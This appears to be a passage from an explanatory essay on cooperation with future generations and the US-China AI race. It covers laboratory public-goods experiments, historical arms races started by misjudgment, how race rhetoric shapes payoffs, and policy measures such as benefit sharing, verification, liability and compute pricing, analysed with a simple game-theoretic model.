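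A selfish generation could also take the 1.5 and pollute anyway, for a total of 2.5, because borrowing alone does not change the 1 it gains by polluting. The scheme therefore works only if something ties the borrowed money to the cuts. The World Climate Bank that Broome and the economist Duncan Foley proposed in 2016 would do this by issuing bonds and spending the proceeds on reducing emissions. People alive today would still have to decide to set up the bank.

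### Paying for trees

Several experiments have tested how much people will give up for those who come later. In 2013 Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues adapted the climate game from the previous section, in which six players try to collect €120. Each player received €40 to contribute or keep and was promised another €45, which the group had a 90% chance of losing if it missed the target. Jacquet describes the study in Edge's *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation*.

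In some groups, successful players received the €45 the next day, and 70% of these groups reached the target. In 11 other groups, the researchers promised to spend the money on planting oak trees, whose benefits would come decades later and go mostly to other people. None of these groups reached the target, although one collected €116.

A selfish player has no reason to contribute to the trees, since a player keeps €40 by giving nothing and €20 by giving a fair share. All the groups contributed something, so the players were not completely selfish. But indifference to the future may not be the only reason they held back. Some may have preferred a different charity, and others may have wanted to help but doubted that the rest of their group would.

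In *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, Hurlstone, Price and colleagues repeated the experiment in Australia with 180 people in 30 groups and added a third condition. In this condition, the money again went to trees, but players also read three short texts during the game. One reminded them that they would die and that their actions would outlive them, another stressed that future people are powerless, and the third described the sacrifices of soldiers in the Second World War.

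| Condition | Average contribution per group | Groups that reached $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Money the next day | $116.80 | 9 of 10 |
| Trees | $77.20 | 2 of 10 |
| Trees, with the texts | $105.20 | 7 of 10 |

The texts appear to have had a large effect, but each condition had only ten groups. Hurlstone and colleagues found the difference between two successes and seven statistically significant, but an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07. The texts also told players outright that they had a responsibility to protect future generations from climate change. Some players may have contributed because they could tell what the researchers wanted.

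### Divided generations

*Cooperating with the future* (2014), by Hauser, Rand and colleagues, describes a game in which players could leave something directly to the next group. Five people shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for another group of five. If they took more, all later groups got nothing. After each group there was an 80% chance that another would follow.

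When players decided separately, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10. But of the 18 pools due to pass to a second generation, only 4 did, and none lasted to the fourth. In most groups, a minority of greedy players used up the pool.

Hauser and colleagues then had players vote on how much each would take, with everyone receiving the median vote. All 20 pools survived in every generation. Selfish players would have voted to take everything, so voting worked only because most players were not selfish. If 68% of people are willing to take a fair share, a group of five succeeds about 15% of the time when all five must do so, and about 81% of the time when three are enough, as with the median vote. Voting also reassured players that others would not take advantage of them, and the share who chose 10 or less rose to 88%.

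Voting protected the pool reliably only when it bound all five players. When it bound only three, the other two could still ruin the pool. In simulations based on the players' choices, 84% of pools lasted 15 generations when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5% when it bound only three.

Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026), in *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, separated the conflict between generations from the conflict within them. They compared generations of three players with generations of one. A lone player could take up to 60 units but had to leave at least 30 for the pool to refill. When choosing for the first generation, 98% of lone players left enough. In the groups of three, only 70% took no more than their fair share. Bayle and colleagues estimate that a pool would last 4.7 of five generations with lone players, but only 1.7 with groups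 of three.

Almost none of the lone players took everything, although doing so would have doubled their earnings and Gardiner's model predicts that a selfish generation would do it. The players in groups probably cared about the future just as much but feared that their restraint would be wasted, like hunters in a stag hunt who doubt the others. However, all the players chose for each position in the sequence before a random draw decided which generation they would belong to. Thinking about every position may have made them more impartial than people who know that they come first.

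### Telling players about their successors

In *When money is not enough*, Testori and Lo Iacono (2026) report two preregistered online experiments with 1,167 and 1,093 Americans. Groups of four shared a pool of 100 units for ten rounds. In each round, every player took 11%, 5% or none of the pool, and the rest grew by 30%. The pool shrank by about 28% a round if everyone took 11% and grew by 4% if everyone took 5%.

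Some groups learned that a successor group would inherit the pool if it still held at least 20 units at the end, and would otherwise earn nothing from the game. Others received a bonus for choosing 5%, had both the bonus and a successor, or had neither. The table shows how many percentage points each treatment added to the chance of ending with at least 20 units, compared with groups that had neither.

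| Treatment | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Successor | 22 | 21 |
| Bonus | 2 | 14 |
| Both | 25 | 27 |

The bonus alone had no statistically significant effect in either experiment. Adding the bonus to the successor made players more likely to choose 5%, but it did not clearly improve the chance of leaving enough. The bonus was also fairly small, raising the reward for choosing 5% to the equivalent of 6.7% of the pool, well below the 11% for the greediest choice.

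The target was easier to meet than the one in Hauser and colleagues' game. A group in which everyone took 11% in five rounds and 5% in the other five would still finish with about 25 units. Testori and Lo Iacono acknowledge that their results may depend on the target being this easy. Groups with a successor also saw after each round whether they were above 20 units, so some of the effect may have come from having a clear goal rather than from concern for the next group.

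### Laboratory generations and real ones

The next "generation" in most of these experiments is a group of strangers living at the same time who play the same game for a few dollars. If their predecessors are greedy, they lose a chance to earn money, but not their homes or their health. The players also know exactly how much they can safely take, whereas governments do not know where the climate's thresholds are. The tree experiments have a realistic delay, but the benefit of the trees is small and spread over a very large number of people.

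These differences can make laboratory players look either more or less generous than real generations. Real people have children and grandchildren, and they can talk to each other and pass laws. But giving up a few dollars is easier than changing how a country produces its energy. The experiments are therefore poor evidence of how much people would sacrifice for the distant future, but better evidence of how distrust among the living can stop them from acting on the concern they have.

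Voting helped in the laboratory because it bound everyone who could use the pool. Real elections bind only one country's citizens, who may fear that other countries will keep emitting. Hauser and colleagues compare partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol, which bound only some countries.

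## Are the payoffs of a race fixed?

The fifth premise of the race argument is that the payoffs are fixed. Critics object that governments often misjudge the payoffs or their rivals, and that describing a rivalry as a race can help to create one. They also argue that countries' interests can change, because they come partly from institutions and past dealings.

Even advocates of racing do not fully accept that the payoffs are fixed. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, these advocates think a government's priorities should be to avoid slowing its own developers and to slow its rival's. A government that restricts chip exports is trying to lower its rival's chance of winning, so it can hardly claim that nobody can change the payoffs.

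### Races that began with a mistake

*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) describes two races in which the United States' rivals were barely competing.

Most of the scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. But in June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme. His armaments minister and physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The American project went ahead, and in 1944 it used 0.4% of the country's economic output.

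Belfield and Ruhl still think the scientists were right to press ahead in 1942, given how little they knew. A German monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of one could justify the project. A government can therefore make a reasonable decision even if it is wrong about its rival.

In the late 1950s, American experts believed that the Soviet Union had a large lead in intercontinental missiles, known as the "missile gap", and might use it for blackmail or a surprise attack. Intelligence forecasts allowed for hundreds of Soviet missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the error by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In 1961 American intelligence, which by then had satellite photographs, concluded that the Soviet Union had four, all at one site. The United States had about forty. The army and navy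 had doubted the gap, but officials had sidelined their views.

Both races continued after the mistakes that started them were discovered. In late 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, but almost all his colleagues stayed. After 1961 the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, reportedly because the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought Congress would not accept fewer. Better intelligence might have kept these races from starting, but by the time it arrived, the war with Japan, the rivalry with the Soviet Union and domestic politics had become other reasons to continue.

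Governments also underestimate their rivals. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter found that the Pentagon's 1960s forecasts of future Soviet missile numbers were mostly too low. *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?* (Trachtenberg, 2020) cites his work as evidence against the common belief that the United States was the main cause of the arms race. The missile gap is therefore a reason to check claims about a rival, but not to assume that the rival is always weaker than it looks.

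Such claims are especially hard to check when they concern AI. Belfield and Ruhl cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could fake advances in AI fairly easily and that others might then spend heavily to match abilities nobody has.

### How talk of a race can start one

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, distinguish the risks of talking about an AI race from the risks of having one. They worry that the talk encourages developers to cut corners on safety and makes conflict more likely, even if no race has begun.

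Talk can start a race by lowering trust. In the RAND example with c = 2, a government should restrain itself only if it is at least 80% sure that its rival will too. Suppose that America and China are each 85% sure of the other, so both hold back. American politicians then start saying that a race is inevitable, perhaps only to get a budget passed. Chinese officials can't tell whether they mean it and become only 75% sure that America will hold back, so China speeds up. American officials take this as proof that the politicians were right, and America speeds up too. Each country now gets 4 instead of 6, even though nobody has changed their mind about the prize or the danger.

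The same fall in trust would make no difference at c = 1, where the countries would race anyway, or at c = 4, where restraint requires only 40% confidence.

What leaders say about a race can also change its payoffs. A president who has told voters that second place would be a national catastrophe will suffer politically if the country comes second. If this lowered the value of second place (B) from 2 to −1, the gain from racing would rise from 1.6 to 2.2. At c = 2, that would turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

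### Who says there is an AI race

Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) makes a similar case and adds that the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies.

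Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper that ÓhÉigeartaigh co-wrote, traces the story to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to a *New Yorker* report, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official decided this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate about a scandal over his company's handling of personal data, said that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors.

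Companies that repeat the story often stand to gain from it, but a company can also profit from a true warning, so China's own plans and actions are better evidence. Its most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about using AI throughout the economy and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Its latest five-year plan, published in March 2026, mentions general AI only as something to explore. The government has not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious national attempt at AGI would probably require. However, the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI, and the government could change its plans.

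*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) finds that the comparison between US-China competition in AI and the Cold War comes largely from officials and commentators who see AI as a matter of national security. Critics say the comparison exaggerates China's abilities and serves technology firms and defence contractors.

There is much less evidence that American talk has changed what China does. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the opening line of America's new AI plan, which declared a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is only an anecdote, but if many Chinese officials reacted the same way, talk of a race could be making one more likely.

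Talk of a race can do harm even if no race follows. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre argued that countries were spending too little on military AI (less than 1% of the defence budget in the United States) for the competition to count as an arms race. But he warned that if armed forces believed they were in a race, they might skimp on testing and deploy unsafe systems.

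The word "race" can also make the prize look larger than it is. An article in Lawfare points out that a race has a finish line and competition in AI does not, and that knowledge about AI leaks so easily that racing ahead often speeds up rivals. Such leaks reduce what a country gains by racing. Soviet spies, for example, copied the American design for the atomic bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely resembled the one dropped on Nagasaki.

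*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how the arms-race story limits regulation at home and reduces international efforts to statements of principle. In 2024, for example, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill. If politicians reject such laws because they think a race is unavoidable, their belief helps keep the payoffs as they are.

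### The same game under another name

An experiment by Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) shows how much the description of a game can affect how people play it. They had Stanford students play a prisoner's dilemma for money over several rounds, telling some students it was called the Community Game and others it was called the Wall Street Game. The rules and the money were the same, but about two thirds of the players cooperated in the first round of the Community Game, compared with about one third in the Wall Street Game.

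The researchers had picked students whom dormitory advisers considered especially likely to cooperate or to defect. These reputations did not predict what the students did. The advisers also greatly underestimated the effect of the name. A second experiment, with Israeli pilots, gave similar results.

The name might have changed what the players wanted, or only what they expected from each other. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues tested this in 2012 by calling the same game either the Community Game or the Stock Market Game. The friendlier name again increased cooperation when both players chose at the same time. But the effect vanished when one player moved first and the other saw that move before choosing. This suggests that the name mainly affected players' expectations, as talk of a race does in the example of America and China.

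This may not carry over well to states. The students played for small sums and knew almost nothing about the game except its name and rules. Governments have years of experience with their rivals and employ people to find out what those rivals are doing. Also, no one can give a rivalry between states a name that both sides will accept. The experiments suggest that a description matters most when neither side can see what the other is doing, so better inspection should make rhetoric less important.

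### Where interests come from

The political scientist Alexander Wendt made a broader criticism in *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992). Many scholars thought that anarchy, the absence of a world government, forces states to compete for power because nobody else will protect them. Wendt replied that states learn from their dealings with each other whether to see one another as enemies, rivals or friends. For example, British missiles frightened the United States less than Soviet ones did, although they could have destroyed American cities too.

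In the RAND model, the value of second place depends on who comes first. If Britain were about to build AGI, the American government might prefer to be first itself, but it would hardly risk a catastrophe to win. It sees danger in a Chinese victory because of how it expects China to behave, as well as what the technology can do.

One of Wendt's examples was Mikhail Gorbachev's attempt to end the Cold War through one-sided concessions. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops, without demanding that the West do the same. Western fears faded over the next few years. But the Soviet Union was also short of money, which gave it another reason to cut. Gorbachev was also still hiding its biological weapons programme, so even a sincere cut in troops was not evidence of restraint with other weapons.

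Wendt did not think states could choose their relations freely. Once two states treat each other as enemies, each one's actions confirm the other's fears, and the pattern is hard to break. He also accepted that one aggressive state can force its neighbours to arm. His argument therefore shows that interests can change, but not that a government can change them in time to prevent a particular race.

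### Technologies that people held back

People seem to have held back some feasible and valuable technologies, which suggests that payoffs don't always force them to develop whatever is useful. The researcher Katja Grace's *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) lists many such cases, including human cloning, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and much of nuclear power. Grace also wrote that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although these bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

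Such a list shows that people sometimes hold back, but not how often, because it leaves out the dangerous technologies they went on to develop. To estimate the rate, we would have to list the technologies that looked feasible, valuable and dangerous at some past date, then find out what happened to all of them. Some apparent restraint may also be secret development. In 1980, for example, a Western author might well have listed biological weapons as a technology the Soviet Union had given up, when it was still developing them in secret.

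Most of Grace's cases also lack the rivalry that makes a race hard to stop. A country that delayed a strep vaccine did not fear that an enemy would get one first. Weapons that rival powers limited are a better test. In 1995, for example, countries agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, although both the United States and China had developed such weapons. But armies gave up little, since they could still use lasers against sensors and many other targets.

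The limits on missile defence were more demanding. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build almost no defences against each other's long-range missiles, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The Soviet Union broke it by building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, which American satellites found in 1983. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. Rivals can therefore hold back for decades, but it probably helped that many experts doubted missile defences would work, and that the defences needed large radars, which were hard to hide.

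### When distrust is the safer mistake

Supporters of racing can accept much of this and still want to race. A rival that races by mistake is as dangerous as one that races for good reasons. In the RAND model, racing is the best reply to a rival that races, whatever the rival's motives. Knowing that China had misread American intentions would help the United States only if it could correct China's mistake.

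The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that AGI is unsafe but fear even more that the other will get it first. Better information about the danger could end such a race only if it made the danger look worse than losing, though better information about the rival might also end it.

Some incentives also stay the same however people describe the race. A company with a better model will earn more money whether journalists write about a race or a shared project. Trachtenberg cites the strategist Colin Gray, who thought that each country builds up its military for many reasons of its own. War on the Rocks cites three studies from the Cold War that were prompted by doubts that each superpower was mainly reacting to the other. The Soviet biological weapons programme, which expanded after the American one had ended, fits this view.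 A country that toned down its rhetoric would have little effect on a rival that was arming for its own reasons.

Finally, a country can lose more by wrongly trusting its rival than by wrongly suspecting it. At c = 2, a country that races against a rival that holds back gets 5.6 instead of 6, a loss of 0.4. A country that holds back while its rival races gets 2.4 instead of 4, a loss of 1.6. A cautious government that is unsure about its rival might reasonably race to avoid risking the larger loss.

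This argument depends on the size of the danger. A side that wrongly holds back always loses 1.6 in the model, but the loss from wrongly racing grows with c and exceeds 1.6 once c is above 3.2. People who think a race could kill everyone therefore have reason to fear mistaken suspicion more than mistaken trust.

It also assumes that the rival does not react. If racing by mistake provoked a peaceful rival into racing too, the country at c = 2 would end up with 4 instead of 6, a loss of 2, which is more than the 1.6 it would lose by trusting the wrong rival. A country that trusted the wrong rival could also start racing once it noticed, and lose less than 1.6. The case for suspicion is strongest when a rival could win before anyone had time to respond.

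### Measures that change the payoffs

In the RAND model, the gain from racing is (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A and B are the values of first and second place and x is the slower country's chance of winning. In the example, the gain is 1.6, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma when c = 1. The table shows how each of four measures could halve the gain.

| Measure | Change in the example | Gain from racing | Who has to agree |
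|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing benefits | The winner gives 2 to the runner-up, so A = 8 and B = 4 | 0.8 | All the racers |
| Verification | Early warning raises x from 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.8 | Both governments, except for what satellites and spies can see |
| Liability | A racer expects to pay 0.8 in damages | 0.8 | Lawmakers or courts in each country |
| Compute pricing | The computing power needed to race costs 0.8 more | 0.8 | Chip suppliers, or the governments that control them |

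Any one of these would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which a country should hold back if it is at least 80% sure that its rival will too. Sharing and verification reinforce each other, and together they would lower the gain to 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and the confidence needed to 40%. If damages or more expensive computing power then also reduced a country's payoff from racing by more than 0.4, restraint would be its dominant strategy.

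### Sharing the benefits

Firms can share benefits by pledging to give away windfall profits, an approach Bova and colleagues studied. They suggest that the pledge should take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no firm risks giving money away alone. In their model, if the firms sign before any of them has a clear lead, a suitable pledge can often make the winner take full precautions and still leave every firm better off. Firms have most to gain from signing when the race is most dangerous, and they rarely want to withdraw after learning how capable their rivals are.

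These results come from a model and have not been tested in an AI race. A partial precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, but many of the others rely on an ally's weapons for protection, so it is hard to say how much the shared technology helped to keep countries from building their own.

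In a 2022 model by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, a leader can gain by sharing technology with a competitor that agrees to leave the race, as long as the competitor is not too close behind. If America and China are nearly level, neither may want such a bargain.

### Checking on rivals

Verification has the best historical record of the four measures. Under a treaty signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each sent inspectors to the other's bases. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the collection in which Kreps and Brundage disagree about racing, nevertheless describes traditional arms control as a poor fit for AGI. It proposes alternatives, including an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses.

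The country that gains least from an agreement also limits how much inspection the agreement can support. In Gan's model of a pause, the inspections needed to deter cheating must cost no more than either country gains from the pause. If America gained a great deal and China only a little, China's gain would set the limit, unless America paid part of China's costs.

Governments can take some steps alone. The United States did not need Soviet permission to photograph missile sites in 1961, and analysts already use satellite images to estimate the size of foreign data centres. These images can show a new building, but not whether the computers inside are training a more powerful model or serving customers.

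### Making developers pay for harm

Liability makes a developer count harm to others among its own costs. Perfect liability would make each lab count all the hazard that its own speed adds. In Gan's model of three labs, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 33%.

Real liability cannot do this for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's expected payment is at most 1% of its value, or $1 billion, so it has only a hundredth of the incentive it should have. If the disaster killed everyone, no one would be left to bring a claim. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts impose extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that companies pay for the risk before a catastrophe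 happens. He would also require them to carry insurance.

The evidence from other industries is encouraging but hard to interpret. In 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* disaster, the United States passed a law that made oil companies liable for much larger sums, and tanker spills in American waters then fell sharply. But the law also required tankers to have double hulls, which prevent spills too.

A country can introduce liability rules without its rivals' agreement, and this may make sense even during a race if the main danger is carelessness by the companies. But the rules do not bind foreign developers, and a government that wants to win may shield its own companies from lawsuits. In 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive on AI liability because it saw no prospect of agreement.

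### Changing the price of computing power

AI developers need enormous computing power, and few companies can make the most advanced chips. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask whether changing the price of computing power could make a race safer. In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between making its AI more capable and making it safer. A more capable AI is more likely to win the race but may take more work to make safe.

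Raising the price of computing power for everyone leads developers to buy less of it for both purposes, which can help or harm. Suppose a developer has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, or odds of 4 to 1, and doubling the computing power for either purpose multiplies the result by 1.41. The developer then halves its spending on both.

| Effect of doubling capability on the odds of safety | Chance of avoiding disaster after the cut |
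|---|---|
| Falls to a quarter | 85% |
| Falls to a half | 80% |
| Falls by 29% | 77% |

More expensive computing power therefore makes the race safer only if safety becomes much harder to achieve as AI becomes more capable. Otherwise, developers lose more safety by cutting safety work than they gain by building weaker systems.

Jensen and colleagues also consider subsidising computing power for one developer. A very large subsidy can bring the risk close to zero, because the others can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can be careful without losing the race. This works only if developers want to win and do not also value having the AI sooner. A modest subsidy can increase the risk, even if it goes to the more careful developer, because its rival may take less care in order to keep up.

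The model could not be solved exactly, so these claims were tested by computer for many combinations of assumptions. No government has tried such a policy for the sake of safety. American export controls make computing power more expensive for Chinese developers, but the controls are meant to keep China behind.

The few countries that dominate the supply of advanced chips and chipmaking machines could act like members of a climate club and offer better terms to anyone who accepted inspection. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have already coordinated some export controls, so such a group could start without China. China would then have to choose between accepting inspection and relying on its own chips, and the offer would become less attractive as those chips improved.

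### When making AI safer speeds up the race

Reducing the danger can also change the game, sometimes for the worse. Rendall and colleagues think that countries might cooperate on safety research even if other agreements fail. Suppose such research lowers c from 2 to 1. If the countries are already racing, each country's payoff rises from 4 to 5. But if both were holding back at c = 2, they now face a prisoner's dilemma, so both start to race and each country's payoff falls from 6 to 5.

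Countries could avoid this by agreeing on inspection or shared benefits before the research succeeds. If early warning raised x to 0.4, the gain from racing would be only 0.8. Restraint by both would then remain an equilibrium at c = 1, and both countries could keep the benefit of safer AI.
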